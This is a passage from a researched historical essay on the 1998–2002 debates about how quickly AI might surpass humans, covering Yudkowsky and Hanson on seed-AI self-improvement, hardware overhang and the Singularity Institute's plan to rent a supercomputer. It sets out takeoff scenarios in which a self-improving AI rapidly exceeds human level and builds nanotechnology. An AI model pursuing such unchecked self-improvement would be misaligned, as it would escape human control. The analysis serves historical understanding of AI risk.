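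He also answered More's point about human scientists, arguing that a program with every human ability would already be well past the human level because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed and precision. He imagined Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, able to wonder how to get a queen to a certain square and have a million moves checked in a fraction of a second. Likewise, an AI might have the equivalent of a visual cortex for code, which would let it perceive a program's structure as directly as people perceive shapes.

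Yudkowsky then gave a stronger version of More's case. All humans operate at roughly the same level of intelligence, which may be a coincidence but may also mark a point where every kind of mind gets stuck. If so, AIs would probably get stuck there too. He answered that the human mind has never been part of a self-improving loop. Genes specify an algorithm, the algorithm wires the brain, and the resulting mind redesigns neither. The human plateau is therefore weak evidence about a mind that can redesign itself. This answer removes a reason to expect AI to stop at the human level, but it doesn't show that AI would jump past it, and Yudkowsky repeated several times in the essay that More could be right.

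### A hundred brains or a tenth of one

On 7 September, Yudkowsky (1998) presented two cases to the list in *Human AI to superhuman*. He thought the amount of hardware might influence the outcome as much as all the design details.

In Yudkowsky's first scenario, programmers understand the brain so poorly that they need a hundred times its computing power to make even a crude, "almost unconscious" imitation. He pictured this AI taking up a tenth of the Internet in about 2018 and still running very slowly. If it ever became as efficient as the brain, it could do everything it did before on 1 percent of its hardware, leaving the other 99 percent free. On Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second for a brain, the machine would perform 10¹⁶. At the brain's efficiency, it could support a hundred human-level minds, or one that ran a hundred times faster, without new hardware. Yudkowsky expected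 the AI to find further savings while it used up the surplus, and to gain the ability to make new hardware with nanotechnology.

This is an early form of the argument from spare hardware, which later writers called hardware overhang. Oddly, it implies that worse programming leads to a more sudden takeoff, because the less efficient the first working AI is, the more hardware its makers have to assemble and the more a better method frees. Bostrom's two estimates for the brain imply a similar surplus, ten times as large.

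The surplus is useful only if somebody finds the better method. Yudkowsky's AI has to find that method while still crude, nearly unconscious and extremely slow. He explained why understanding architecture would help such a program, but not how the program would gain that understanding. Human programmers might find the method first, which would free up the hardware just as well.

In the second case, human programmers do better than evolution did, and the AI reaches human-equivalent ability on a tenth of the brain's power. Yudkowsky thought it might run on the Internet of 1998, or on a single supercomputer twenty years later. This AI has no hardware to spare. If it is also no better than its makers at finding savings in the code, it could stay at the human level for years, "through two or three additional doublings of power". With a doubling every eighteen months, three doublings take four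 and a half years and bring the machine up to eight-tenths of a brain. Yudkowsky set the upper limit at ten years, enough for a hundredfold increase from a tenth of the brain's power to ten times, but did not say where the limit came from. If the AI has to wait for those doublings, its takeoff depends on new hardware that people have to build.

Yudkowsky nevertheless believed that the world already had enough computing power. "We passed the point of no return in 1996," he wrote on 18 September, in one of the surviving posts from the exchange with Finney and colleagues. He said that with a Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a brain, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years. With substantially less power it would probably take ten years, but he still thought he could do it using a large fraction of the existing Internet. He expected the Singularity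 to follow between an hour and a year later.

Six days later, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected an AI with 10¹³ operations per second, code as efficient as a human's and a grasp of architecture to optimise itself far beyond the human level and arrive at nanotechnology. By Moravec's estimate, 10¹³ operations per second is a tenth of the human brain's computing power. Yudkowsky had said in his essay that an AI with so little power might be stuck for years if the relation among the three properties was "exactly right", but he now expected it to break through. SETI@home's volunteers were soon supplying that much power, but from computers scattered across the Internet. Yudkowsky had allowed for "a penalty for badly distributed programming" but had not estimated its size.

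### Whether the easy improvements run out

Hanson asked what Yudkowsky's growth estimates were based on, if not comparison with other things that had become more intelligent. People had been improving themselves for a hundred thousand years, and Hanson saw little in that record to support a jump. He argued that people try the easiest and most valuable improvements first, so the remaining ones get harder, and this offsets their growing skill. Large, easy improvements are very rare, and most growth comes from many small ones. Growth also comes from the whole world economy improving, rather than from a single creature improving itself. He asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long series of easy improvements.

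The point about easy improvements applies most directly to Yudkowsky's self-improvement loop. Hanson later stated it as a small model, which Yudkowsky quoted with thanks. In the model, an AI has a list of ideas for optimising itself, and each idea either fails or makes the AI 10 percent better. A better AI gets through ideas faster, but it has already tried the most promising ones.

Hanson did not say how quickly the ideas get harder, and the speed of the takeoff depends largely on that. If each successful idea makes an AI 10 percent more efficient, it needs about 48 of them to become a hundred times more efficient, the amount in Yudkowsky's first hardware case. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that the first idea takes a week. If each idea requires 5 percent more work than the last, the AI speeds up faster than the work grows, and all 48 take about 20 weeks. If each requires 10 percent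 more, the speedup and the extra work cancel out, and the AI needs 48 weeks. At 20 percent more, it needs over thirteen years.

Yudkowsky agreed that any one mind would work through its list in this way, but he thought an AI that finished its list might draw up a new one, because it would be smarter than when it began. He compared it to a climber on a ladder whose arms grow longer at each rung, and who either reaches the next rung or hangs there until a human gives a boost. Hanson objected that programmers also try the best architectural changes first. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the levels an AI pushes itself through, and that if a jump in intelligence yields no new list, the AI has bottlenecked. The second point is true by definition, but it identifies their disagreement, which was over whether a smarter mind finds easy improvements faster than it exhausts them. EURISKO, the nearest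 thing to an example, had stalled.

On the economy, Yudkowsky argued that human societies advance steadily because they mix many levels of ability. Geniuses run out of ideas before a breakthrough can build on itself, but another genius eventually arrives to end each bottleneck. He saw an AI as closer to a single person. If all the world's physicists had exactly the same brainpower, he wrote, they would make no progress on gravity until they were all Newtons, and would then stay Newtons for centuries until they all became Einsteins. This is a good argument that an AI would progress in steps, but a poor argument that it would progress quickly, since physicists who were all Newtons would wait at least as long for relativity as real physicists did.

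The two also disagreed about how common large wins had been. Yudkowsky saw "breakthroughs and bottlenecks" everywhere, from the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons to the history of AI, which he described as a few big wins among many useless failures. The big wins he listed were the speech-recognition program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-finding program Copycat, and EURISKO. He thought slow improvement came only from human intervention or added power.

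Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, replied that half a dozen insights would fit on one page. He argued that if they accounted for most of the progress, anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else, which was plainly false. He added that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that researchers had found most of the big wins and now had to collect huge numbers of small pieces of knowledge, which was the aim of Lenat's next project, CYC. Yudkowsky wrote the page, with a sentence or so for each win, and said that a short insight can take years to understand. As an example, he stated general relativity in two sentences. He also said that Lenat was wrong and that CYC had failed all its major goals.

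Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen commentators, doubted that the examples were big wins. Neural network research had begun in the 1940s, and it was still hard to prove that it had helped. If advances like these produced the singularity, he wrote, the average person would need "a century or so" to notice. Neural networks did turn out to be a very big win, and nearly all the leading AI systems of the 2020s are built from them. But they first needed an enormous increase in computing power, and most people noticed them only with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, almost eighty years after Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described artificial neurons in 1943. Neural networks, the best example on Yudkowsky's list, therefore fit his view of insight, but they also fit his opponents' view of how quickly progress would come.

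But small steps do not rule out a fast takeoff. John Clark asked what would happen if AI needed a billion small insights but the rate of discovery rose astronomically. Hanson replied, in effect, that someone first had to explain why the rate would rise so much. The abrupt events of history seemed to him to be changes in growth rates. Cro-Magnons, for example, may have begun to multiply faster, but their numbers did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

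### Vinge on faster machines

Vinge's own case for speed relied more on hardware than Yudkowsky's did. *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998) quotes Vinge's reply to the commentators, in which he argued that natural selection tests adaptations in the real world, while humans can run simulations in their heads and so adapt several orders of magnitude faster. People were now building devices that could run simulations faster than their own biological "hardware", and Vinge thought the next speed-up might look vertical compared with everything in human history.

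Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up as the processors driving it get faster. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over a hundred thousand years in which brains ran at the same speed, and that during the last century computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney suggested that the world's computers were still below the threshold of power at which they would have much effect, but that within a few decades their total power would exceed that of all human brains. Hanson replied that even if total computing power was what mattered, it would then double perhaps every two years, which might still be too slow for Vinge's scenario.

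A takeoff might also come through new hardware. In an earlier essay, *Staring into the Singularity*, Yudkowsky had imagined human-equivalent computers taking over the design of computers. They double their speed in two years, then, thinking twice as fast, double it again in one year, and again in six months. The intervals keep halving, so computing power becomes infinite after four years. Hanson pointed out that chips had not begun to improve faster as more people designed them, and he did not expect twice as many researchers to halve the doubling time. Damien Sullivan added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, which had so far produced steady exponential growth, and he saw no reason for it to become explosive. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was not plausible and said he had meant it only to illustrate positive feedback. If anything, he thought it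 pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology and any improvement in the quality of thought.

Replying to More, Vinge described a future in which better hardware hardly helps. He asked readers to imagine that it was 2050 and human-level AI had never arrived, and to explain why this had been obvious all along. His explanation was "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", a rule that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but if it were, Yudkowsky's hundredfold surplus would help much less than it seems, because each further step of the same size would require another hundredfold increase in hardware power.

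Yudkowsky gave two reasons for expecting more from extra power. He believed that people became noticeably smarter when more neurons served a particular ability, though he admitted that he was relying on personal observation and that the claim was hard to prove. He also cited Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, which had become qualitatively better by searching more moves. But chess programs gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their speed doubles, the relationship Vinge's rule describes.

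In mid-September Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called it "really foolish" to bet. He thought the most likely was a very fast takeoff through "fine-grained distribution", meaning systems made of many small, networked parts. The second most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Hanson then gave up. He wrote that he had built the discussion around Vinge's analysis, but that Vinge's opinions about speed turned out not to be part of his concept, and Vinge was unwilling to defend them.

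### What the model rested on

Hanson asked Yudkowsky which processes he would accept as comparisons, offering options that ranged from the evolution of the biosphere to the growth of cities. He also asked what evidence could support Yudkowsky's theory if he accepted none of them. Yudkowsky accepted none, and reasoned instead from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, his long description of a seed AI. He said his theory had advanced far enough "to disprove, but not to prove". He had already told Hanson, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

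Parts of the model do not depend on the design. An AI's hardware is close to fixed in the short run, since new chips take years, and programmers knew from daily experience that better code gets more out of the same machine. It is reasonable to infer that an AI that became a better programmer could improve its own code further. But only the design supports the claim that architecture is the last serious bottleneck, and nobody had built it. In a list of projections on 10 September, Yudkowsky himself wrote "Begin guesses" above the last two. One was that a sudden snap would carry the AI far above human abilities, the step More had doubted. The other was that the AI would then find fast ways to make more computing power.

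Hanson wrote the model out as equations and asked why a breakthrough was plausible rather than just logically possible. Yudkowsky answered that when growth depends on the level already reached, any reasonable function gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is mathematically wrong. If the rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the level reached, the level rises with the square root of time, so it keeps rising without exploding. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year also grows in proportion to its size, yet it takes more than twenty years to double. Yudkowsky himself put little trust in such formulas, and two weeks earlier he had offered to bet all his worldly possessions that a real AI would not follow one of them.

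Hanson had real evidence, but it came from economies, schools and laboratories. Yudkowsky fairly objected that none of these is a mind that can rewrite its own machinery. Hanson thought the difference was smaller than Yudkowsky claimed, because a culture can redesign itself by changing what it teaches its children. The two resumed the argument in 2008, in the debate that Hanson and colleagues published, and Hanson has kept to his view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that most innovation consists of many small things and that, measured by citations, no academic field advances in large lumps. He thinks AI progress is unlikely to come in lumps large enough for human-level AI to arrive without much warning.

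## The Singularity Institute's plans for hardware, 1999–2001

Yudkowsky meant to build the kind of AI he had described to Hanson. On 1 January 2000, in *SITE* (Yudkowsky 2000), he invited the Extropians to read his plan and gave 2010 as the target date, provided that work began soon. In *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 2000), he proposed a nonprofit institute to organise the work and a new AI industry to share the cost. Somebody also had to make sure that a computer capable of running the AI existed and that the project could use it.

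Most of the plan concerns software. Volunteers would develop an open-source programming language called Flare and an open-source AI toolkit called Aicore. Businesses would adopt them because they made programs cheaper to write and debug. Researchers would eventually turn the best version of Aicore into the seed AI, which Yudkowsky called Elisson. He allowed four years to start a commercial gold rush and six for everything else.

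### A race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he thought AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to weapons that would wipe out humanity if nobody intervened. He estimated when each technology would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others came first. He put AI at 2020. His midpoint for nanotechnology had been 2012, but after reports of breakthroughs and large investments he moved it to 2010 or earlier. Unless someone sped up AI development, AI would therefore arrive about ten years after nanotechnology. He would have preferred to finish by 2005, though he admitted that this was a little unrealistic.

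The estimate for nanotechnology was badly wrong. Nobody has yet built the general-purpose molecular machines he feared. Without that deadline, he would have had much less reason to hurry.

Nanotechnology might also supply the hardware. If it came before AI, Yudkowsky thought the best response was to have a "brute force" seed AI already designed for the first nanocomputers. It would compensate for its lack of intelligence by searching far more possibilities. His example was Deep Blue, which he believed had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, making it perhaps a billionth as smart. He overstated the machine's speed tenfold, but the step from chess to designing minds is the weaker part of the argument. Chess has exact rules for what counts as a win, while a program searching for better minds needs some way to recognise one. Yudkowsky left open whether brute force could reach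 human intelligence, but he thought our evolutionary history made it worth trying.

In April 2000, Yudkowsky argued that a human-level AI would be valuable even if it ran a million times slower than a person. He said it could run faster on next year's hardware, or persuade IBM to provide more of this year's. He could also put a seed AI on a CD and ask Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology, to run it on the first nanocomputer. Next year's hardware would have made little difference. At that speed, the AI would take about 2,700 years to do a day of human thinking, and if computing power doubles every eighteen months, it would take thirty years to reach human speed. Reaching it sooner would have required a great deal of money or a nanocomputer.

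### From the Internet to a rented supercomputer

Yudkowsky originally planned to run the finished seed AI, the "Last Program", across the Internet. He wrote long sections on this for an earlier draft but cut them, mainly because he feared public or government opposition. A program that needs a large part of the Internet is hard to keep quiet and gives legislators an obvious target. He also thought that too much could go wrong with running it this way. He still believed that the Internet was powerful enough, and he recommended promoting encrypted Internet traffic in case the project needed distributed computing after all.

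Yudkowsky now expected to use a supercomputer. Once a small version of Elisson showed enough promise, the Institute would look for a machine to run it properly. Suitable hardware might already be in the basement. If not, the Institute would quietly rent the best machine available for a few days, at a cost of "a couple of million bucks". If that machine was too weak, the researchers would keep working and try again when a much better one came out. He hoped for supercomputer vendors who would either believe in the project or deliberately ignore it.

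Two million dollars was a reasonable guess at the price. ASCI White cost about $110 million, or roughly $75,000 a day over four years, so that sum would have covered nearly a month at cost. It was less certain that the machine was powerful enough, since it had only about a twentieth of the computing power Moravec estimated for a brain. But the fastest supercomputers had passed his estimate by 2005, so the plan's hardware would have been available by either target date if its owners had been willing to rent it out.

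Yudkowsky did not expect the AI to depend on rented hardware for long. He thought it very unlikely to stop at the human level, and he wanted the Institute to have a small nanotechnology laboratory ready for it. He thought a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins might be enough, and would be easier to get than a supercomputer. With these, he guessed, the AI would develop full molecular nanotechnology in a couple of days, or a couple of weeks at most. He said he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be completely wrong.

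How much computing the Institute could afford depended on its donors. Yudkowsky described four stages of funding and warned that even the orders of magnitude were guesses.

| Funding | Work it would support | Access to computers |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000–$12,000 | Legal work to register a nonprofit | None |
| $100,000–$1 million | At least one developer each for Flare and Aicore | Desktop machines for the staff |
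| About $10 million | Full-time teams and perhaps a minimal Elisson project | Supercomputer time difficult to obtain |
| $100 million–$1 billion or more | Full-scale research on Elisson | Possibly the Institute's own supercomputer |

He thought the project could begin with about $100,000 and would need $300,000 to stay alive for three years. The Foresight Institute, an established nanotechnology nonprofit, spent $404,000 in 1997. An organisation of that size could pay programmers, but renting a supercomputer even once would cost several times its annual budget.

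### Keeping the chip industry healthy

By 2000, supercomputers increasingly consisted of thousands of ordinary Pentium processors wired together, so their price depended on the market for desktop computers. Yudkowsky worried about that market because the cost of building a chip factory kept doubling while customers were starting to wonder whether they needed the fastest new machine. He thought AI might keep them upgrading if everyday programs became noticeably smarter with more computing power, as Deep Blue had. Their purchases would then pay for the factories that also supplied the supercomputers.

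He also hoped AI would change chip design. Manufacturers put all their transistors into one complicated processor, he argued, because programmers did not know how to use a thousand simple ones. Once Aicore could rewrite existing programs for simple processors, chipmakers could put a thousand on each chip, and supercomputers might have a billion. That should be more than enough for a seed AI, but he did not rely on it because new hardware takes so long to develop. Chips with thousands of small processors later arrived in graphics cards, and most AI now runs on their descendants. Demand from computer gamers funded the early development of these chips, and human programmers learned to use them without an AI to rewrite the code.

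The plan still included a smaller role for the Internet. Through a "Planetary AI Pool", AI programs on people's computers would exchange useful rules and bits of code. This would apply an enormous amount of computing power to small improvements, but Yudkowsky did not expect it to start a takeoff, because each program's computer would limit its intelligence. He wondered whether the programs would find all the easy improvements in the first two days and nothing of interest after that. Hanson had raised much the same objection to seed AI itself.

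### Developing the program without the machine

Renting a supercomputer for a few days makes sense only if programmers can develop the AI on something smaller. Yudkowsky had recognised this difficulty in December 1999, when IBM announced Blue Gene. IBM planned for the machine to run at 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain. Yudkowsky thought any "half-decent seed AI" could adapt its software to Blue Gene's hardware. He was more worried that the seed might need such hardware before it could learn to rewrite its own low-level code or, worse still, that people might need it to develop the seed's architecture.

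His worry anticipated how AI developed. In the 2020s, developers of the leading systems have needed their largest computers for weeks or months of training before they have a capable program. A group using similar methods that could afford a supercomputer only for the last few days would have no capable program to run on it.

### A smaller team and a smaller machine

Soon after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky set most of the plan aside. In a note at the top of the document, last modified in April 2001, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary. The Institute now intended to have a private team build the seed AI in three stages, rather than develop its software in the open. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, which might make it possible to build one with fewer resources. The old plan remained as a fallback.

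This reversed one of the plan's main arguments, that a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. The Institute based the change on theory, since it had no seed AI to test.

The Institute's next major document, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), was about giving such an AI benevolent goals, and used the AI theory in a companion work, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, as background. Yudkowsky expected AIs to improve far past the human level very quickly, partly because they could add computing power and because transistors are much faster than neurons. He therefore still expected extra hardware to contribute to the takeoff, even if a small team could begin without much of it.

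The only specific figure for that starting point comes from a reader's memory. On 16 August 2001, Charles Hixson told the Extropians in *The Dazzle Effect* that a seed AI was supposed to need at least 32 processors running at 2 GHz (Hixson, 2001). He thought he had seen this in *Creating Friendly AI* but was not sure, so the figure is weaker evidence of the Institute's view than Yudkowsky's own statements.

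A machine of that size would have been modest even then. If each processor completes one operation per cycle, the total is 64 billion operations per second, a little more than the Avalon cluster's speed in 1998 and about 1/1,600 of Moravec's estimate for a brain. In February 1999, Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to run on a Beowulf cluster in 2010, but if Hixson remembered correctly, a sufficient cluster was already on sale.

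Hixson expected a system with twice the minimum power to cost around $10,000 by the end of 2001, and a rack of 64 linked computers to cost less than $20,000 by early 2002. These prices were too low. Ten thousand dollars for 64 processors is about $156 each, but Intel's first 2 GHz chip went on sale later that month at $562. In September, a list member reported in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance* that a plug-in board with a 2 GHz processor and a disk cost about $700. At that price, the 32 boards for the minimum system would cost $22,400 and 64 would cost $44,800, excluding the cost of connecting and housing them. A small company could still have afforded either.

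Leitl replied to Hixson the same day, asking why the minimum was not 42 processors, or 420. He also objected that an AI would be short of memory bandwidth, the rate at which processors can fetch data, and that putting more processors on one shared connection would not help. Hixson's network had a similar problem, because he wanted links carrying 3.2 billion bits a second and the standard expansion slots in a PC could handle only about a third of that. The machine would therefore have done less useful work than the number and speed of its processors suggested.

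### What a low threshold would mean

If a seed AI needs as much computing power as a brain, a small group has to wait for the industry to build a suitable machine and then find the money to use it. If 32 ordinary processors are enough, the group can start as soon as somebody finds the right design, but so can everyone else. Hixson expected that by the middle of 2002 any reasonably profitable business would be able to afford enough computing power. He also repeated the claim that more power makes it easier to end up with an AI, "though not necessarily a friendly one". A group that believed this had to work out how to make an AI safe before powerful computers became common.

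Leitl agreed that more computing power made AI easier, but he thought there was a threshold. He argued that even if the Moon were made of "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, it would take a lot of hard work before it became dangerous. In May 2001, Yudkowsky had also assumed a threshold, but a hardware one. He thought existing computers would either be enough for a fast takeoff or leave a seed AI running with no significant effect on society.

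Nobody could say how much hardware the program would need without knowing how it would work, so a low estimate made before it was written mostly reflected confidence in its design.

### What the Institute did

The Institute became known for its theoretical work and never rented a supercomputer to run a seed AI. Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) divided the workings of a mind into five levels, from code up to deliberation. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he revised his account of what a friendly AI should try to do. In 2012, the charity evaluator GiveWell explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why it had no plans to recommend the Institute to donors. The Institute was later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

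Yudkowsky came to regard the hurry as a mistake. When he wrote the plan, he worried that the Institute's board might lose its nerve once the AI was ready, or insist on unworkable safety rules. In autobiographical essays from 2008, he wrote that in the late 1990s he had expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover the right goals for itself. He added that an AI built on this assumption could have been disastrous if it had worked. By 2008 he wanted researchers to work out how to give an AI safe goals before anyone built a powerful one.

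Eliezer Yudkowsky later changed his mind about access to hardware. In March 2023, he called in *Time* for governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. He wanted them to keep lowering the limit, because better training methods would let developers do more with less hardware.

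## Lanier and Kurzweil on whether faster hardware leads to intelligence, 2000–2001

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued about the question in public in 2000 and 2001, reaching a much larger audience than the Singularity Institute, whose plans circulated on a few mailing lists. Kurzweil had founded companies that made reading machines and speech-recognition software. Lanier was a musician and a pioneer of virtual reality. Both expected computers to keep getting exponentially faster, and neither thought speed alone would make them intelligent. Kurzweil thought people would get the missing software by studying the brain, while Lanier saw little sign that anyone was developing it.

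### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, using 49 machines from the twentieth century. The number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law describes only the era of integrated circuits. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors came earlier, each replacing the previous technology when it could not be improved further. Kurzweil expected flat chips to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to replace them.

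He explained the growth with a simple model. Better computers help engineers design the next ones, which produces steady exponential growth. Spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the growth rate itself rises exponentially. His equations imply this, but he solved them incorrectly, and the growth rate in his printed solution rises only linearly. The formula he fitted to the historical data does have an exponentially rising growth rate.

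Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, two hundred times Moravec's estimate. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power "around 2020" in one passage and in 2023 in another. He didn't think the exact figure mattered, because if it were a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about nine years. That assumes growth keeps accelerating. If computing per dollar instead doubled every two and a half years, the delay would be twenty-five years.

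Kurzweil called enough hardware necessary but not sufficient for intelligence. For the software, he proposed copying the brain's methods. He said researchers could slice and scan a frozen brain, and by about 2030 could send billions of blood-cell-sized robots through a living one. They would not need to reproduce every connection. Like Moravec, he took the genome's small size as a sign that the brain consists largely of repeated patterns, and he thought a programmer who understood a pattern could write software that did the same job. His best evidence was Lloyd Watts's working model of part of the human auditory system, which used far less computation than the neurons it imitated.

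Kurzweil used "Singularity" for the nearly vertical stretch of this curve. He wrote that mathematically there would be "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that it would look abrupt only to people whose minds had not been enhanced. He expected most people to merge with their machines, and the machines to improve through millions of small advances, each of which paid for itself. He recalled that the three surviving competitors in the speech-recognition business stayed very close in quality, because customers would pay perhaps a quarter of the price for last year's version and nothing for the one before. A single machine is unlikely to pull far ahead in a market like that. Hanson had also described progress as many small steps across a whole economy, though he expected much slower progress than Kurzweil did.

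### Lanier's laptop

Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism". Its adherents held that people are patterns of information and that computers would overtake them in about 2020. Much of the essay is philosophical, but Lanier said readers could judge his technical objection separately. He thought the adherents had confused the ideal computers of theory with the real ones people know how to build.

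Lanier accepted that in thirty years a cheap computer might be a million times faster than his own. But he thought programmers were not writing much better software for faster machines, which he called the "Great Shame" of computer science. If anything, he saw a reverse Moore's law, in which programs become slower and more bloated until they use up whatever the hardware provides.

Lanier's main example was a program that built a search index of the files on his laptop. In 1990 it took about an hour. Ten years later, on a far faster laptop, he had to leave it running overnight. Lanier gave several reasons for this. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the data, a computer that is a hundred times faster but holds a hundred times as much data will take a hundred times longer. The parts of a computer also improve at different rates,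 and his laptop's disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to the disk. This was probably the main cause of the slowdown, since the work of indexing grows only slightly faster than the amount of text.

Lanier blamed the rest on "brittleness": software "breaks before it bends". The larger a program gets, the more old code it contains, and the more often pieces written for different purposes don't fit together. Programmers could plan ahead to spare their successors this trouble, but fast hardware keeps them hurrying to release the next version.

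Lanier then discussed an idea very close to a seed AI. Some of his colleagues imagined a neural network running on Linux, growing with Moore's law until it had a flash of insight and rewrote the operating system. He objected that in every known case, the parts of a system that change quickly cannot change very much. Germs become resistant to a drug within years, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He therefore expected decades of better hardware and mediocre software to produce a "planet of helpdesks", with almost everyone employed in keeping computers running. He allowed that unforeseen intellectual advances might prevent this.

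### Dinosaurs and speech recognition

In November 2000, Lanier and Kurzweil spoke one after the other at an event in Atlanta. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. He argued that someone could draw a similar curve from Sputnik through Apollo and the space shuttle to the recent failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was coming to an end. Dinosaurs had also grown larger and larger, but it would have been wrong to predict from this that their descendants would touch the Moon. Lanier thought that exponential trends were real but local, and that they ended.

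The Extropians had already noticed a weakness in this kind of graph. In January 1999, while discussing a talk by Kurzweil, Hal Finney pointed out that on a similar graph by Moravec, the machines of the 1990s clustered at the top of what had been a wide band. Moravec attributed this to competition, which now removed slow machines from the market sooner. If so, part of the upward bend came from slow machines disappearing rather than from fast ones improving more quickly.

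Kurzweil (2001) published his reply, *One Half of an Argument*, in July 2001, eight months after the postscript. He argued that a bigger animal is not always better off, but cheaper computing always has an advantage, so the pressure to improve it never goes away. He also accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism". His example was the biochemists of 1985, who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome. Many of them could not believe that anyone would finish the whole genome in fifteen years.

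As evidence that software had improved, Kurzweil cited speech recognition, his own field. A $5,000 program in 1985 had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training by its user, while a $50 program in 2001 had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. He also invited Lanier to try doing real work on a fifteen-year-old computer. Lanier had made the narrower complaint that computers had become slower to respond to a keypress, and he seems to have been right about that. When the programmer Dan Luu timed a range of machines in 2017, an Apple IIe from 1983 took 30 milliseconds to display a typed letter, and several recent Windows computers took more than 100.

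Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years. His evidence was that three or four people at his company could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more in the mid-1970s. This is roughly a twelvefold gain in 25 years, or one doubling every seven years, and it relies on his memory. Even on Kurzweil's figures, Lanier was right that software lagged behind hardware. Over thirty years, hardware performance that doubles every year grows about a billionfold, while productivity that doubles every six years grows 32-fold.

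Kurzweil therefore needed a way to get intelligence without writing all of it by hand. He pointed to copying the brain and to "self-organizing" methods such as neural networks, in which a fairly simple program adjusts itself to examples. He thought these methods could make a system more complex without making it brittle, though he did not call them an easy shortcut.

Kurzweil also corrected the dates Lanier had attributed to him. He expected brain-equivalent hardware for $1,000 by 2020, the software by about 2030, and the Singularity in perhaps 2040 or 2050. These dates are hard to reconcile with his smooth curve. In his essay, he expected $1,000 to buy the power of about a thousand brains by 2030, so the first program able to think like a person would have about a thousand times the computing power it needed. Yudkowsky had based his 1998 argument for a sudden jump on a surplus a tenth that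 size, but Kurzweil expected the Singularity to take another ten or twenty years.

### Sceptics at Stanford and on the list

In April 2000, some months before Lanier's essay appeared, Kurzweil and Moravec faced sceptics at a Stanford symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held the event. Kurzweil claimed that something like Moore's law applied to software as well. John Holland, who had pioneered genetic algorithms, asked him why, and Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools. Holland thought people understood intelligence too poorly to get far without a much better theory. He compared AI to fusion power, on which governments had spent billions over five decades with little progress.

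John Koza, who evolved programs by a process resembling natural selection, had a more specific objection. He found that his programs needed about 10¹⁵ operations to learn something equivalent to perhaps a second of brain activity, which took months on ordinary computers. Kurzweil replied that once a program has learned a skill, anyone can copy the program, so the skill has to be learned only once. Both points hold for modern AI, in which companies use enormous amounts of computing to train a model and then run many copies of it.

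Someone in the audience asked whether the computers of 2000 could run a machine intelligence if people a century later had worked out how to write one. Kurzweil and Moravec seemed to think those computers had too little memory and speed. An Extropian who attended understood why memory mattered, but asked the mailing list why the program couldn't just run very slowly. He found Holland, one of the sceptics, well spoken and Kurzweil's and Moravec's opening talks boring. He was harshest about the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, though he largely agreed with him.

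Lanier got a more mixed reception. Leitl (2000) sent the essay to the Extropians in *Lanier's losing his edge?*, saying that Lanier was "not stupid" but had committed several non sequiturs. Dan Fabulich replied the same day that it was "a fantastically good piece of work". In the Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier Takes On "Cybernetic Totalists"*, an editor who shared the extropians' outlook gave what he admitted was an uncharitable summary of the argument, that Lanier was virtuous and everyone else was evil and deluded. In 2002 Jacques Du Pasquier passed on a response from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, one of Lanier's targets: "Grow up and do some real criticism, worth responding to."

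In a post to a programmers' mailing list, *AI project. =)*, Assumpcao (2002) pointed out that programmers already knew how to produce photorealistic three-dimensional worlds and lacked only machines fast enough to do it. Faster hardware helps at once in such cases, but nobody in 2002 could say whether the main obstacle to AI was the method or the machine.

### The hardware and the brain scans since 2001

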